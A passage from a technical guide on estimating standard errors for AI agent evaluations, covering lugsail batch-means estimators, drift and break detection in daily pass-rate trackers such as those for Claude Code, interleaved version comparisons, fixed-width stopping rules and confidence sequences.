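Self-conditioning can make a lugsail estimate badly wrong, as an extreme case shows. Suppose an agent starts with an imaginary record of 18 passes and 12 failures, and its chance of passing each new job equals the share of passes on its record so far, including the imaginary ones. The process is stationary, with an expected pass rate of 60% at every position, but the effect of early results never fades. Each run settles at its own pass rate, and the averages of 900-job runs have a standard deviation of 8.9 points.

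Within each run, the results behave like independent draws at that run's own rate. The sample autocorrelation is close to zero, doubling the batch size changes little, and the lugsail standard error is about 1.6 points. Only about 30% of runs give a nominal 95% interval that contains 60%. Even though every run used the same model, tasks and hardware, the process does not mix, which has the same consequences as the permanent differences between runs described earlier.

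### Memory and code that carry over

Some agents are designed to carry lessons from one task to the next, so the order of the tasks matters. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests a method that helps an agent correct a mistake and remember how. Of the successful corrections, 76.9% still worked the next time the agent faced the task, and 67.3% the time after that. For an agent that simply tried again, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%.

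If lessons also help with related tasks, a clustered standard error is no longer enough, because results from different tasks affect each other. A better design is to run the sequence several times, clearing the memory and shuffling the tasks before each run, and to compute the standard error from the spread of the sequence averages. The evaluator can also plot the average score at each position across the sequences to see how much the agent learns. A single sequence isn't enough for this, because scores could also improve if the later tasks happened to be easier.

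Code can carry problems forward in the same way. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues had agents write a program and then extend it in three to eight stages. Each stage began with a fresh conversation, so only the code carried over. Programs passed their core tests in 64.6% of stages at the start and 35.5% at the end. In 77% of trajectories, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Instructions to write better code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline. Some of the fall in test results may reflect harder requirements at later stages, since the pass rate on the hidden functionality tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%.

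A steady trend makes the lugsail estimate too large, which is the opposite of self-conditioning's effect. Suppose the pass rate falls in a straight line from 65% to 35% over 900 jobs, and the results are otherwise independent. The true standard error of the average is 1.6 points, but the over lugsail with batches of 30 and 10 gives about 2.6 points. It counts the decline as positive autocorrelation because early batches tend to be above average and late ones below.

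The interval is therefore wide enough for the average of these 900 jobs, but it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast. The average is 50%, but the agent is passing only 35% of jobs by the end and may do worse on the next 900. Subtracting a fitted line would improve the standard error for the average but would not make the average a better forecast. If scores change with position, the evaluator should report them by position, such as for the first and last hundred jobs, with standard errors from the spread between runs. Trajectories with three to eight stages, like those in SlopCodeBench, are too short for a lugsail estimate, and clustering by problem is the natural choice.

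### Language models as Markov chains

There is a theoretical argument that language models always satisfy the assumptions eventually. A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and this limit is called its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats every possible content of the window as a state. At each step the model adds a token, and once the window is full it also drops the oldest one. With T possible tokens and room for K of them, the number of states is T + T² + … + T^K, which is enormous but finite. The next state depends only on the present one.

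The argument requires every token to have a positive probability at every step. The model can then get from any full window to any other in K steps, which makes the chain irreducible and aperiodic (it doesn't cycle through states with a fixed period). As *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) explains for a simpler text model, these two properties guarantee a single stationary distribution, and averages along one trajectory converge to their expected values under it. The chain's dependence on its past states also decays exponentially fast, so it formally meets the mixing condition of Vats and Flegal.

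Common settings can violate the requirement. A model that always picks the most likely token is deterministic, so it eventually repeats a state and then cycles forever. The prompt can affect which cycle it enters. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens can cause similar problems.

Even where the result holds, convergence may be far too slow to matter. Write P_n(i, j) for the probability of being in state j after n steps from state i, and π(j) for the stationary probability of j. Zekri and colleagues prove that for n of at least K,

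| P_n(i, j) − π(j) | ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in K steps, and ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down.

There are T^K full windows and the probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so ε can't be larger than 1/T^K. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, that limit is less than 10^−4,698. The bound doesn't fall to 1% until the model has produced more than 10^4,700 tokens. Zekri and colleagues illustrate convergence with an ε of one in a million, which is far too large for a model of realistic size.

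This is only an upper bound, and a real model may converge much faster. In their toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, convergence took about 300 steps at the standard sampling temperature and 30 at twice that. At a temperature of 0.2, which makes the model strongly favour its most likely token, it had not converged after a million steps. Nobody can do the same calculation for a full-sized model, because its transition matrix is far too large.

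The stationary distribution would also be the wrong target for most evaluations. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so a model that has reached it retains no trace of its instructions. Agent software usually prevents this by repeating the instructions, which changes the chain. What happens next also depends on files, databases and websites outside the context window. Knowing that the text has a stationary distribution is therefore almost no help in judging whether 900 scores from an agent are enough for a lugsail interval.

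### Where the assumptions come close to holding

Lugsail intervals are best suited to services that run for a long time and keep returning to their normal state. Suppose an agent answers a steady stream of similar support requests, starts each one with a fresh context, and has its workspace restored after every 50 requests. If the restoration is complete, results from before and after it are independent, so the mixing condition holds.

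Restarts can also fix the problem in the example of the agent that gets stuck. Suppose a monitoring program detects the loop and restarts the agent after 50 stuck steps. The agent then alternates between about 99 working steps and 50 stuck ones, so its long-run score is 99/149, or 66%. A log of 10,000 steps contains about 67 such cycles, for which the ratio formula gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. With restarts, a longer log does make the average more precise.

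If the evaluator knows when the restarts happened and trusts that they were complete, the ratio formula is better than a lugsail estimate because it needs no batch size and has no bias from splitting cycles. Jones and colleagues point out that cycles are useful only if the process returns to its starting state often enough. An agent with a growing context would almost never do so by chance, so in practice the cycles have to come from deliberate resets.

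The lugsail becomes useful when resets are partial or unrecorded. A backlog of requests, a cache or a shared database may survive a reset and make neighbouring cycles alike. As with repeated rollouts of a task, both batch lengths should be multiples of the cycle length, which is 50 requests here. With 9,000 requests, the over lugsail could use 60 batches of 150 and 180 batches of 50.

The evaluator should still compare the early and late parts of the log, and check whether scores depend on the time since the last reset. Tran-Truong and Le recommend something similar for agent traces: test whether the chances of moving between states stay the same over time, and split the data if they don't. A short log may have too little data to show a change, so even one extra run from a clean start is useful. If the two runs' results differ by much more than their lugsail standard errors can explain, at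 least one assumption has failed.

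## Evaluation logs gathered over days or weeks

Commercial agents run on services that change from week to week, so a log gathered over a month may not describe a single system. For example, Marginlab, which has no ties to the large model developers, tests Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code every day on the same 50 tasks from the software-engineering benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. It reports the pass rate by day, week and month.

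### The daily tracker

Marginlab models the results as independent coin flips. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to exceed 13.8 points to count as significant with 50 runs, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400. The first threshold is 1.96 times the standard error for independent data at a pass rate of 54%. The other two are lower than the independence model implies, since dividing the first threshold by the square root of the increase in runs gives 5.2 points for 350 runs and 2.6 for 1,400.

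At the end of January 2026, the tracker reportedly showed a fall from 58% to 54% over 655 runs. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, one poster called the drop statistically significant. If the runs were independent and the 58% baseline were exact, the threshold for significance would be 3.8 points, which the 4-point fall only just exceeds. If the baseline came from another 655 independent runs, the threshold would be 5.4 points.

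A member of the Claude Code team replied that a fault was introduced in the software around the model on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January. That could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. A fall of four points over 655 runs is about 26 fewer passes. Three days of testing is 150 runs, so to account for all of them the fault would have had to lower the pass rate by about 17 points on those days.

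### Two errors in opposite directions

The coin-flip model overstates the daily noise because the tasks are the same every day, so differences in their difficulty add no variation from day to day. In one of the SWE-bench configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times, the average pass rate was 63.5% and the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, whereas coin flips would give 2.2. If Marginlab's tasks behave similarly, the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points instead of 6.9, and the daily threshold could be about 7 points instead of 13.8.

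The model also treats runs on the same day as independent, so it underestimates the noise. A slow server or a faulty update can affect all 50 runs at once, and the problem may last into the next day.

Take a hypothetical agent with a 60% pass rate, tested 50 times a day for 30 days. Each day has its own effect, which raises or lowers the pass rate for all 50 runs. The day effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the correlation between one day and another falls as 0.8^k when they are k days apart. Apart from that, the runs are coin flips. In squared percentage points, the variance of the 30-day average has two parts:

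- The coin flips contribute 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,500, which is 1.6.
- The day effects contribute 3² × (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) / 30, which is 2.7.

The standard error is √4.3, or 2.1 points, compared with 1.3 points from the coin-flip formula. (This uses the long-run variance. The exact sum over 30 days gives 2.0.)

The next table combines the two errors. For the rows with repeated tasks, it assumes that reusing them halves the coin-flip noise, as in the SWE-bench example. The standard errors, in points and from the exact sums, are:

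| | One day (50 runs) | One week (350 runs) | 30 days (1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Same tasks every day, no day effects | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Coin flips with day effects | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Same tasks every day, with day effects | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

With both errors present, the coin-flip standard error is too large for a single day, about right for a week and too small for a month. A tracker could therefore miss a real drop on the day it happens and report false drops in its monthly figures.

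More runs per day would help with only part of this. In the Hacker News discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench recommended 300 tasks, with five or ten repetitions a day. Five repetitions would mean 1,500 runs a day, 30 times the existing 50. In the hypothetical example with coin flips and day effects, that increase would lower the 30-day standard error only from 2.0 points to 1.5, because the day effects would remain. Marginlab's developer put the API cost of the existing 50 runs at $100 to $150 a day.

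Whether day effects count as noise depends on the question. An overloaded server's effect on results is part of how well the agent worked in January. But to judge whether a model update caused a lasting drop in performance, an analyst has to allow for the variation that would have occurred without the update.

### A month is 30 observations

A lugsail estimate can be too low even with 1,500 runs. The square-root rule gives batches of 38 runs, which cover less than a day. In the example with coin flips and day effects, the over lugsail with batches of 38 and 12 gives an expected standard error of only 1.4 points, because its batches are too short to include the correlation between days.

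Batches need to contain whole days, so the log is effectively 30 daily averages. With batches of six and two days, the over lugsail's expected standard error is 1.8 points, much closer to the true 2.0. However, the log has only five six-day batches, and the variance estimate would be negative in about one log in eight. Thirty batches of six days would take half a year, and few commercial agents stay the same that long.

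The correlation is also hard to detect in the daily averages. Their lag-1 autocorrelation is only 0.13, because most of the variation in a daily average comes from the coin flips. If the 30 days were independent, an estimate anywhere within about ±0.36 would be unremarkable. Yet the correlation doubles the variance of the monthly average. An evaluator who finds no significant autocorrelation in 30 days therefore can't assume that the days are independent.

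### How much do runs on the same day share?

The 3-point day effect is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured one for a commercial coding agent, but there is evidence that shared conditions can matter.

The clearest measurements concern hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The tests used the same tasks and agent software on six set-ups with different computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher on the most generous set-up than on the strictest. The strictest set-up shut down any container that exceeded its allotted memory, even briefly, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts, compared with 0.5% when there was no cap.

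Fewer crashes explain only part of the gap. As resources rose to three times the recommended level, errors fell to 2.1% but scores barely changed, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, scores rose faster than errors fell, because agents could use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. These were deliberate differences between set-ups, not day-to-day changes, but they show how far a score could move if someone reconfigured the test machines halfway through a log.

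Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day. They thought slower responses at busy times were probably the cause, but they did not measure the effect. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tried to measure this kind of variation in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They sent GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, with the model version, prompt and settings fixed. They found no long-term drift, but reported daily and weekly cycles that explained 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the score by 14 points between peak and trough.

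Tschisgale and Wulff's figures suggest that the real cycles are much weaker. The six cycles they list have a combined power of 0.0014. If that is 20% of the total, the total variance is about 0.0069. This is close to the variance that averages of ten independent answers would have without any cycles, which is 0.26²/10 = 0.0068, given that individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26. They also tested about 88 frequencies separately at the 5% level, which would produce about four false positives by chance.

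Smaller studies give mixed evidence on whether results change from day to day. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a GPT-4.1 agent responded faster at the weekend, but its average scores were fairly stable over five days. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tests on leading models once a day in late August 2026, and the top three models often swapped places. A single run of 100 tests is noisy enough to reorder closely matched models even when the models haven't changed.

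In September 2025, Anthropic described three service faults that had overlapped during the previous weeks. InfoQ (2025) reports that one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Another, starting on 25 August, corrupted output from Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third, a compiler bug, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

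The routing fault could affect a whole rollout because, according to an unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. According to the same summary, the fault began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests and spread after a load-balancing change on 29 August. A daily log from that month would contain a small break followed by a much larger one.

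Evaluations can easily miss such faults. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A stable pass rate is therefore only weak evidence that the service has stayed the same.

### Drift and breaks

Day effects that come and go are compatible with a stationary process. A lasting change isn't, and it affects the variance estimate differently.

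Suppose an agent's pass rate rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 over 1,500 runs, for example because its developer keeps improving it, and the results are otherwise independent. The block averages are then spread almost evenly over a range of width 0.4. An even spread over a range of width D has a variance of D²/12, which is 0.0133 here. Batch means multiplies the variance of the block averages by b, so the drift adds about 0.013 × b to the estimate:

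| Batch size b | From the coin flips | From the drift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 2.5 points |
| 150 | 0.23 | 2.20 | 4.0 points |
| True value | 0.23 | 0 | 1.2 points |

(The drift column includes a small correction for the number of batches.)

The lugsail correction amplifies the effect of drift because it raises any estimate that grows with the batch size b. The zero lugsail multiplies the drift term by 1.5 and the over lugsail by 1.67, so with batches of 150 and 50 the standard error reaches 5.1 points.

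A sudden break has a similar effect. If the pass rate jumps by D after a share f of the runs, the break adds f(1 − f) × D² × b, where b is the number of runs per batch. A jump of 11 percentage points halfway through a log adds 0.003 × b. With week-long batches of 350 runs, that is more than four times the variance of a single result.

*Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (Casini, 2021) shows that changes in a process make its autocovariances look as if the correlation lasted for a very long time. This distorts estimators with long windows, and tests that use them with fixed-smoothing critical values, more than it distorts estimators with shorter windows. Long windows and larger critical values are the standard advice for strong correlation in a stationary log, so an evaluator needs to check for drift and breaks before choosing a long window. Casini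 finds that estimators avoid the problem if they also smooth over time, comparing each part of the log mainly with nearby parts.

A standard error that is too large can hide the change a tracker is meant to find. Suppose the pass rate drops from 60% to 50% halfway through 1,500 independent runs. The difference between the two halves has a true standard error of 2.6 points, so the drop is nearly four standard errors. Batch means with b = 150, centred on the average of the whole log, gives a standard error of 4.2 points, so the same drop is only 2.4 standard errors.

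The interval describes only the past average, as in the earlier example of a falling pass rate. For the agent that rises from 40% to 80%, it is centred on 60%.

### Checks for drift and breaks

The simplest check for drift is to plot the estimate against b. The curve should level off, but with drift it keeps rising in roughly a straight line. Strong correlation can look the same in a short log, since it also makes the estimate rise over a long range of b. Plotting the daily averages also helps, because a trend or step may be obvious there.

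A change-point test looks for a break at an unknown date. One common version, the CUSUM test, adds up the deviations from the overall average in order and finds the point where the running sum is furthest from zero:

C = max over k of | Σ (score − average) for the first k scores | / √(n × long-run variance).

In a long stationary log, C exceeds about 1.36 only 5% of the time. The test requires the long-run variance, so ignoring the correlation causes false alarms. In a long log with the same mix of coin flips and day effects as the hypothetical example, a test that assumes independent runs would report a change about half the time, even though the day effects only fluctuate around a fixed average.

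With the correct variance, the test isn't very sensitive. In the 30-day example, a lasting drop halfway through would have to be about 11 points for the test statistic to typically reach the critical value. If the evaluator estimates the variance from the same log, a real break raises the estimate and makes the test even less sensitive. Rechecking the results every day adds false alarms, which the next section covers.

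Known dates are much more useful because the evaluator can compare the average before and after a model release, a new version of the agent software or a reported fault, without searching for the split with the largest difference. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, uses a separate baseline for each model version. Claude Code's baseline was about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, while the baselines for three versions of OpenAI's Codex stayed between 54% and 58%. Brown sells access to competing models and so has an interest in showing that these models drift, but the separate baselines make sense because a single average across both Claude versions would not describe either one accurately.

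Testing a control model alongside the commercial agent can show whether the test itself has changed. The evaluator runs the same tasks every day with an open-weight model on their own hardware, keeping every version fixed. If the control's pass rate falls along with the commercial agent's, the cause is probably the task environment, the grader or the machines. If only the commercial agent gets worse, a change by its provider is a more likely cause.

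When days are missing from the log, closing the gap puts scores from several days apart next to each other, and filling it with the overall average makes the log look less variable than it is. Tschisgale and Wulff filled nine missing time points out of 702 with the average, which hardly matters, but filling five days out of 30 would. It is better to keep the calendar dates and compute the covariance at each lag from the pairs of days that both have scores. An outage may also remove the days on which the agent would have done worst, so the evaluator should report how many runs failed to finish. *Agents of Discovery* had five failed runs on Monday and four on Wednesday, and its comparison of scores across days includes only the successful runs.

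### Splitting the log at known changes

If a change has a known date, the evaluator can split the log there and compute an average for each segment. To estimate the long-run variance, they should subtract each segment's average from its scores and keep each block within one segment. If the correlation seems similar in every segment, they can pool the variance estimates, as with several runs of one agent.

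Frequent changes soon make the segments short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
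- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write shorter messages reduced the quality of the code. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop.

The start and end dates of these changes would split a log of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 for March and April into seven segments, two of them only three days long. But an agent that starts each task in a new session and works without a long pause would never trigger the idle-session bug, and the new default reasoning effort would not affect a test that sets its own. If neither change applies, the log has three segments, of 46, 4 and 11 days.

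The dates may only become known much later. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not reproduce these problems at first, and the company published the dates on 23 April. Its status page for the earlier faults, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models in September 2025, when the company was already deploying fixes. OpenAI announced changes to GPT-5.6 Sol on 29 July 2026, after Cummins-Mburu and colleagues had seen signs in a nine-day trial that the model was getting worse. Evaluators should therefore save the time, software version, model name and settings of every run, so they can split the log again when new information appears.

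### Running old and new versions side by side

To compare two versions, it is better to alternate between them than to test one after the other. Suppose an evaluator has the 1,500 runs of the hypothetical example and wants to compare an old version with a new one. The standard error of the difference depends on the design:

| Design, with 750 runs per version | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
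| Old version for 15 days, then the new one for 15 days | 3.6 points |
| 25 runs of each version every day for 30 days | 2.5 points |
| The same, with both versions attempting the same tasks | 1.3 points |

In the first design, the day effects differ from one fortnight to the next. In the second, both versions share each day's conditions, so the day effects cancel. The third also removes differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. The third design's result again depends on the assumption that repeating tasks halves the coin-flip noise, and it applies only to those tasks.

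Interleaving also removes most of the need for a lugsail estimator. The evaluator subtracts the old version's pass rate from the new version's on each day, which gives 30 differences. If the day effects cancel completely, the differences are independent, and an ordinary t interval with 29 degrees of freedom is enough. If bad conditions hurt one version more than the other, some correlation will remain, so the differences are still worth plotting in date order.

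Matching tasks is standard in the statistics of model comparisons. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which repeats a single coding task 52 times for each of its pairings, uses Miller's formulas for error bars, paired comparisons and sample sizes. Matching on time is just as easy if the evaluator can still run the old version. Users can usually install a particular version of agent software, but they can't run the old system if a provider changes something on its own servers and keeps no public copy. The evaluator then has only the before-and-after comparison, ideally with a control system that ran through the same period.

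If each day's 50 runs all start at 9 a.m., any effect of that hour is in every daily average, and no standard error computed from the log will include it. Starting each run at a random time turns this bias into ordinary noise and spreads the runs over more servers. In an interleaved design, the order of the two versions should also be random, so that neither always runs in the quieter hours. Anthropic recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days, and Tschisgale and Wulff recommend covering whole weeks. Their evidence for a weekly cycle is weak, but covering whole weeks takes no extra work in a test that already runs every day.

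## Stopping an evaluation when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator who doesn't know how strongly scores are correlated can't work out in advance how many results they need for a useful interval. They can instead keep collecting results until the interval is narrow enough, which MCMC researchers call a fixed-width stopping rule.

### The rule and the effective sample size

The evaluator updates the variance estimate as the log grows and stops the first time that

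1.96 × √(estimated long-run variance / n) ≤ target half-width.

Flegal and Gong (2013), in *Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations*, compare three ways to set the target width of the interval: a fixed number, a fraction of the average, and a fraction of the standard deviation of a single score. A fraction of the average works badly when the true average is close to zero, which is often the case for the difference between two similar agents. Flegal and Gong recommend using a fraction of the standard deviation, which amounts to waiting for a minimum effective sample size.

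To see why, write σ² for the variance of one score, L for the long-run variance and e for the interval's full length in standard deviations of one score. The full length is 2 × 1.96 × √(L/n). Requiring it to be at most e × σ and squaring both sides gives

4 × 3.84 × L/n ≤ e² × σ².

The effective sample size is n × σ²/L, so the condition becomes

effective sample size ≥ 4 × 3.84 / e².

For e = 0.10 this is 1,537, after rounding up. A pass/fail score with a 60% pass rate has a standard deviation of 49 points, so the interval is 4.9 points long, or about ±2.5 points. The number of actual results depends on rho:

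| e | Half-width at a 60% pass rate | Effective sample size | Results at rho = 0.5 | At rho = 0.9 | At rho = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9.8 points | 97 | 290 | 1,800 | 9,500 |
| 0.20 | 4.9 | 385 | 1,150 | 7,300 | 38,000 |
| 0.10 | 2.4 | 1,537 | 4,600 | 29,000 | 152,000 |

Flegal and Gong report excellent results with e = 0.02, which requires an effective sample size of about 38,000. That size is realistic for many samplers but not for most agents. Even 29,000 results would take 19 months to collect at 50 a day, and the system would probably change before then.

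Estimating several averages together requires a larger effective sample size. For e = 0.05, Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia give thresholds of 6,146 for one average, 8,123 for three and 8,831 for ten. The `minESS` function in mcmcse calculates these thresholds.

### Why low variance estimates do more harm here

In a log of fixed length, the variance estimate is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. A stopping rule ends the evaluation at the first check where the estimate is low enough, so it tends to stop when the estimate is too low. If the estimate is too high, the evaluation continues, and a later estimate may be low enough to end it.

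Downward bias in the variance estimate makes stopping too early more likely. With rho at 0.9, reaching a half-width of 10 points takes about 1,750 results. Based on the estimators' expected values and the square-root batch size, plain batch means would stop at about 1,300 results and the over lugsail estimator at about 1,870.

The run can stop much earlier by chance. Suppose the first check comes at 900 results. For normally distributed scores with the same autocovariances, batch means would give a half-width of 10 points or less in roughly 19% of runs, compared with 4% for the over lugsail estimator. At 900 results, an interval of ±10 points contains the true average only about 84% of the time.

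In their ten-series simulation, Vats and Flegal also tracked the estimated effective sample size, as a share of n, as the series grew longer. Averaged over 100 replications, the estimates from batch means and the zero lugsail were substantially too high and fell toward the true value, while those from the over lugsail rose toward it from below. Overestimating the effective sample size would end a simulation early.

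Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia saw a similar pattern in a credit-risk model with 19 coefficients, though the true value is unknown. After 200,000 draws, the average estimates were about 3,780 for batch means, 3,650 for the zero lugsail and 3,430 for the over lugsail, so the choice of estimator changed the estimate by only about 10%.

Even the over lugsail estimator overestimates the effective sample size if its batches are too short. In the earlier log of 900 results with rho at 0.98, it does so by a factor of about 2.6.

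### The minimum run length

A stopping rule also needs a minimum log length, because very short logs can look perfectly precise. With a 60% pass rate and rho at 0.9, the first 30 results are all passes or all failures in about a quarter of runs. Any variance estimate is then zero, so a rule without a minimum would stop there and report a pass rate of 100% or 0%.

Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia suggest using the required effective sample size as the minimum number of results. This makes sense when correlation is positive, since n results then carry at most as much information as n independent ones. But for e = 0.40 it allows a check after only 97 results, far short of the 1,800 needed at a rho of 0.9. Requiring at least 30 full-length batches as well is safer. With the batch sizes suggested earlier for the zero lugsail, 30 batches take about 1,080 results at a rho of 0.9 and 3,270 at 0.98.

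The batches must also keep growing with the log. The theory requires the variance estimate to converge to the true value with probability one, which Flegal and Gong call strong consistency. Under weaker forms of convergence, estimates that are far too low can keep occurring however long the log gets, and the rule may stop at one of them. Lugsail estimators are strongly consistent if the original estimator is, but the batch means estimator with a fixed number of batches is not.

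Jones and colleagues tested stopping rules on four MCMC problems, with at least 2,000 repetitions of each. Every method's estimated coverage at the stopping time was below 95%, but only batch means with a fixed 30 batches fell significantly short on all four problems. That method also stopped too early.

They also tried stopping when a standard diagnostic indicated that the running average had settled. On a simple problem, this rule stopped after about 130 to 200 draws on average, while a fixed-width rule with a half-width of 0.005 ran for about 2,500. Stopping by the diagnostic gave a mean squared error 16 to 21 times as large, so an average that looks stable may still be too imprecise to use.

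### Stopping at the first significant result

In the theory for fixed-width rules, coverage at the stopping time approaches 95% as the target width shrinks to zero. This doesn't justify checking an ordinary interval every day and stopping as soon as it shows a significant difference.

When a width rule stops an evaluation depends mostly on how much the scores vary, whereas a significance rule stops it when the average happens to be extreme. Suppose an agent's true pass rate equals its baseline, and an evaluator tests the difference at the 5% level each day for 30 days. Even with an accurate standard error, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of the 30 tests will be significant, and this chance approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

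### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence allows repeated checks. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with 95% probability at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence has an interval at every sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967, according to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018).

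The simplest version spreads the 5% error over all sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, assigns an error of 6 × 0.05/(π²n²) to sample size n. These errors add up to 5%. For scores between 0 and 1, the half-width is

√[ ln(2/error at n) / (2n) ].

After 900 independent results this gives ±9.9 points, compared with ±3.2 for an ordinary interval at a 60% pass rate.

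Large-sample versions are narrower. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) developed them for independent scores and for martingale-type dependence, which doesn't include ordinary autoregressions. Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, extended them to more general time series in November 2026. Their interval is

average ± σ̂ × √[ (nh² + 1)/(n²h²) × ln((nh² + 1)/0.05²) ],

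where σ̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance and h is a positive constant that the evaluator fixes in advance. Setting h² to 8.2 divided by the expected final length gives the best multiplier at that length, which is 3.04 instead of 1.96. To reach ±2.5 points in the log with rho at 0.9, an evaluator would then need about 70,000 results rather than 29,000.

Limiting when the checks can happen reduces the cost. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, developed intervals that are valid only between a starting length and a fixed multiple of it, so far for independent or martingale-type data. Clinical trials often use a small number of planned checks instead. If the standard error is accurate, the multipliers are:

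| When the evaluator may stop | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| At one length fixed in advance | 1.96 |
| At any of five equally spaced checks | 2.41 |
| At any length from n to 10n | About 2.8 |
| At any length, with no upper limit | At least 3.04 |

### Using a lugsail estimate in a confidence sequence

Ge and Liu treat each score as a function of a series of independent random inputs. They measure dependence by how much a score changes when they replace one past input with an independent copy. This change must shrink quickly enough as the replaced input gets older. The scores also need slightly more than a finite variance, as in the ordinary theory.

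The process doesn't have to be stationary, and its spread and correlation may change over time. But the theorem for the estimated variance requires that the average have no lasting trends or breaks, which would distort σ̂. The guarantee also applies only to long logs. In two simulations with weak autocorrelation, coverage became adequate after about 50 observations.

The relative error of the variance estimate must shrink faster than 1/ln(n). Ge and Liu prove that it does for a class of lag windows that includes the Bartlett window but not the lugsail windows, which can give negative estimates. They describe this restriction as a technical convenience. A lugsail estimate based on the Bartlett window is twice one Bartlett estimate minus another, so it satisfies the condition if both of those do. This argument covers the zero and over lugsail with a lag window, but not lugsail batch means.

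Ge and Liu also tried a zero lugsail (the flat-top Bartlett window) in simulations that included a rho of 0.9. Ordinary intervals missed the true value too often under continuous monitoring, and they found no substantial differences between windows. But their Bartlett and flat-top estimates used only n^(1/3) lags, or 17 at 5,000 observations. With rho at 0.9, a Bartlett window of that length captures little more than half of the long-run variance. The larger multiplier doesn't correct this bias, so the over lugsail with longer windows, which they did not test, may be a better choice.

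### Sequential methods in AI evaluation

Researchers use sequential methods to evaluate AI systems, but no published evaluation appears to combine a confidence sequence with a long-run variance estimate. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build confidence sequences for a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, assuming that the answers are independent. They also try to choose the most informative question at each step, but picking questions at random sometimes works better.

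In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests needed 25% to 35% fewer simulations than a fixed batch of 2,000 to compare two robot control policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses a similar design, in which the evaluator sets the significance level and the maximum number of trials before starting.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to a verifier's scores within a single trajectory to detect whether the agent is likely to fail. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) tests whether each decision an agent makes in deployment was correct. It uses e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence with an expected value of at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. An average of e-values keeps this property no matter how the decisions depend on one another.

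For separate tasks with fresh environments, an evaluator can apply a confidence sequence for independent data to the task averages. For a single long-running agent, the evaluator needs one designed for dependent data.

### A stopping procedure

An evaluator who only wants a precise average can use the fixed-width rule with an over lugsail estimate:

1. Choose the target half-width, and a maximum number of results that the budget allows.
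2. Set the minimum length, using a pilot run or an earlier log to get a rough value for rho.
3. Fix the checking schedule. A handful of widely spaced checks gives the rule fewer chances to stop on a low estimate.
4. Fix the batch-size rule, r, c and the method for the critical value. If an estimate is zero or negative, continue to the next check.
5. At each check, recompute the interval from the whole log. Stop if it meets the target, or if the log has reached its maximum length.

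The schedule shouldn't depend on computing time, which is negligible for a few thousand scores. For fast data streams, *Principles of Statistical Inference in Online Problems* (Leung and Chan, 2022) describes estimators that update in constant time as each score arrives.

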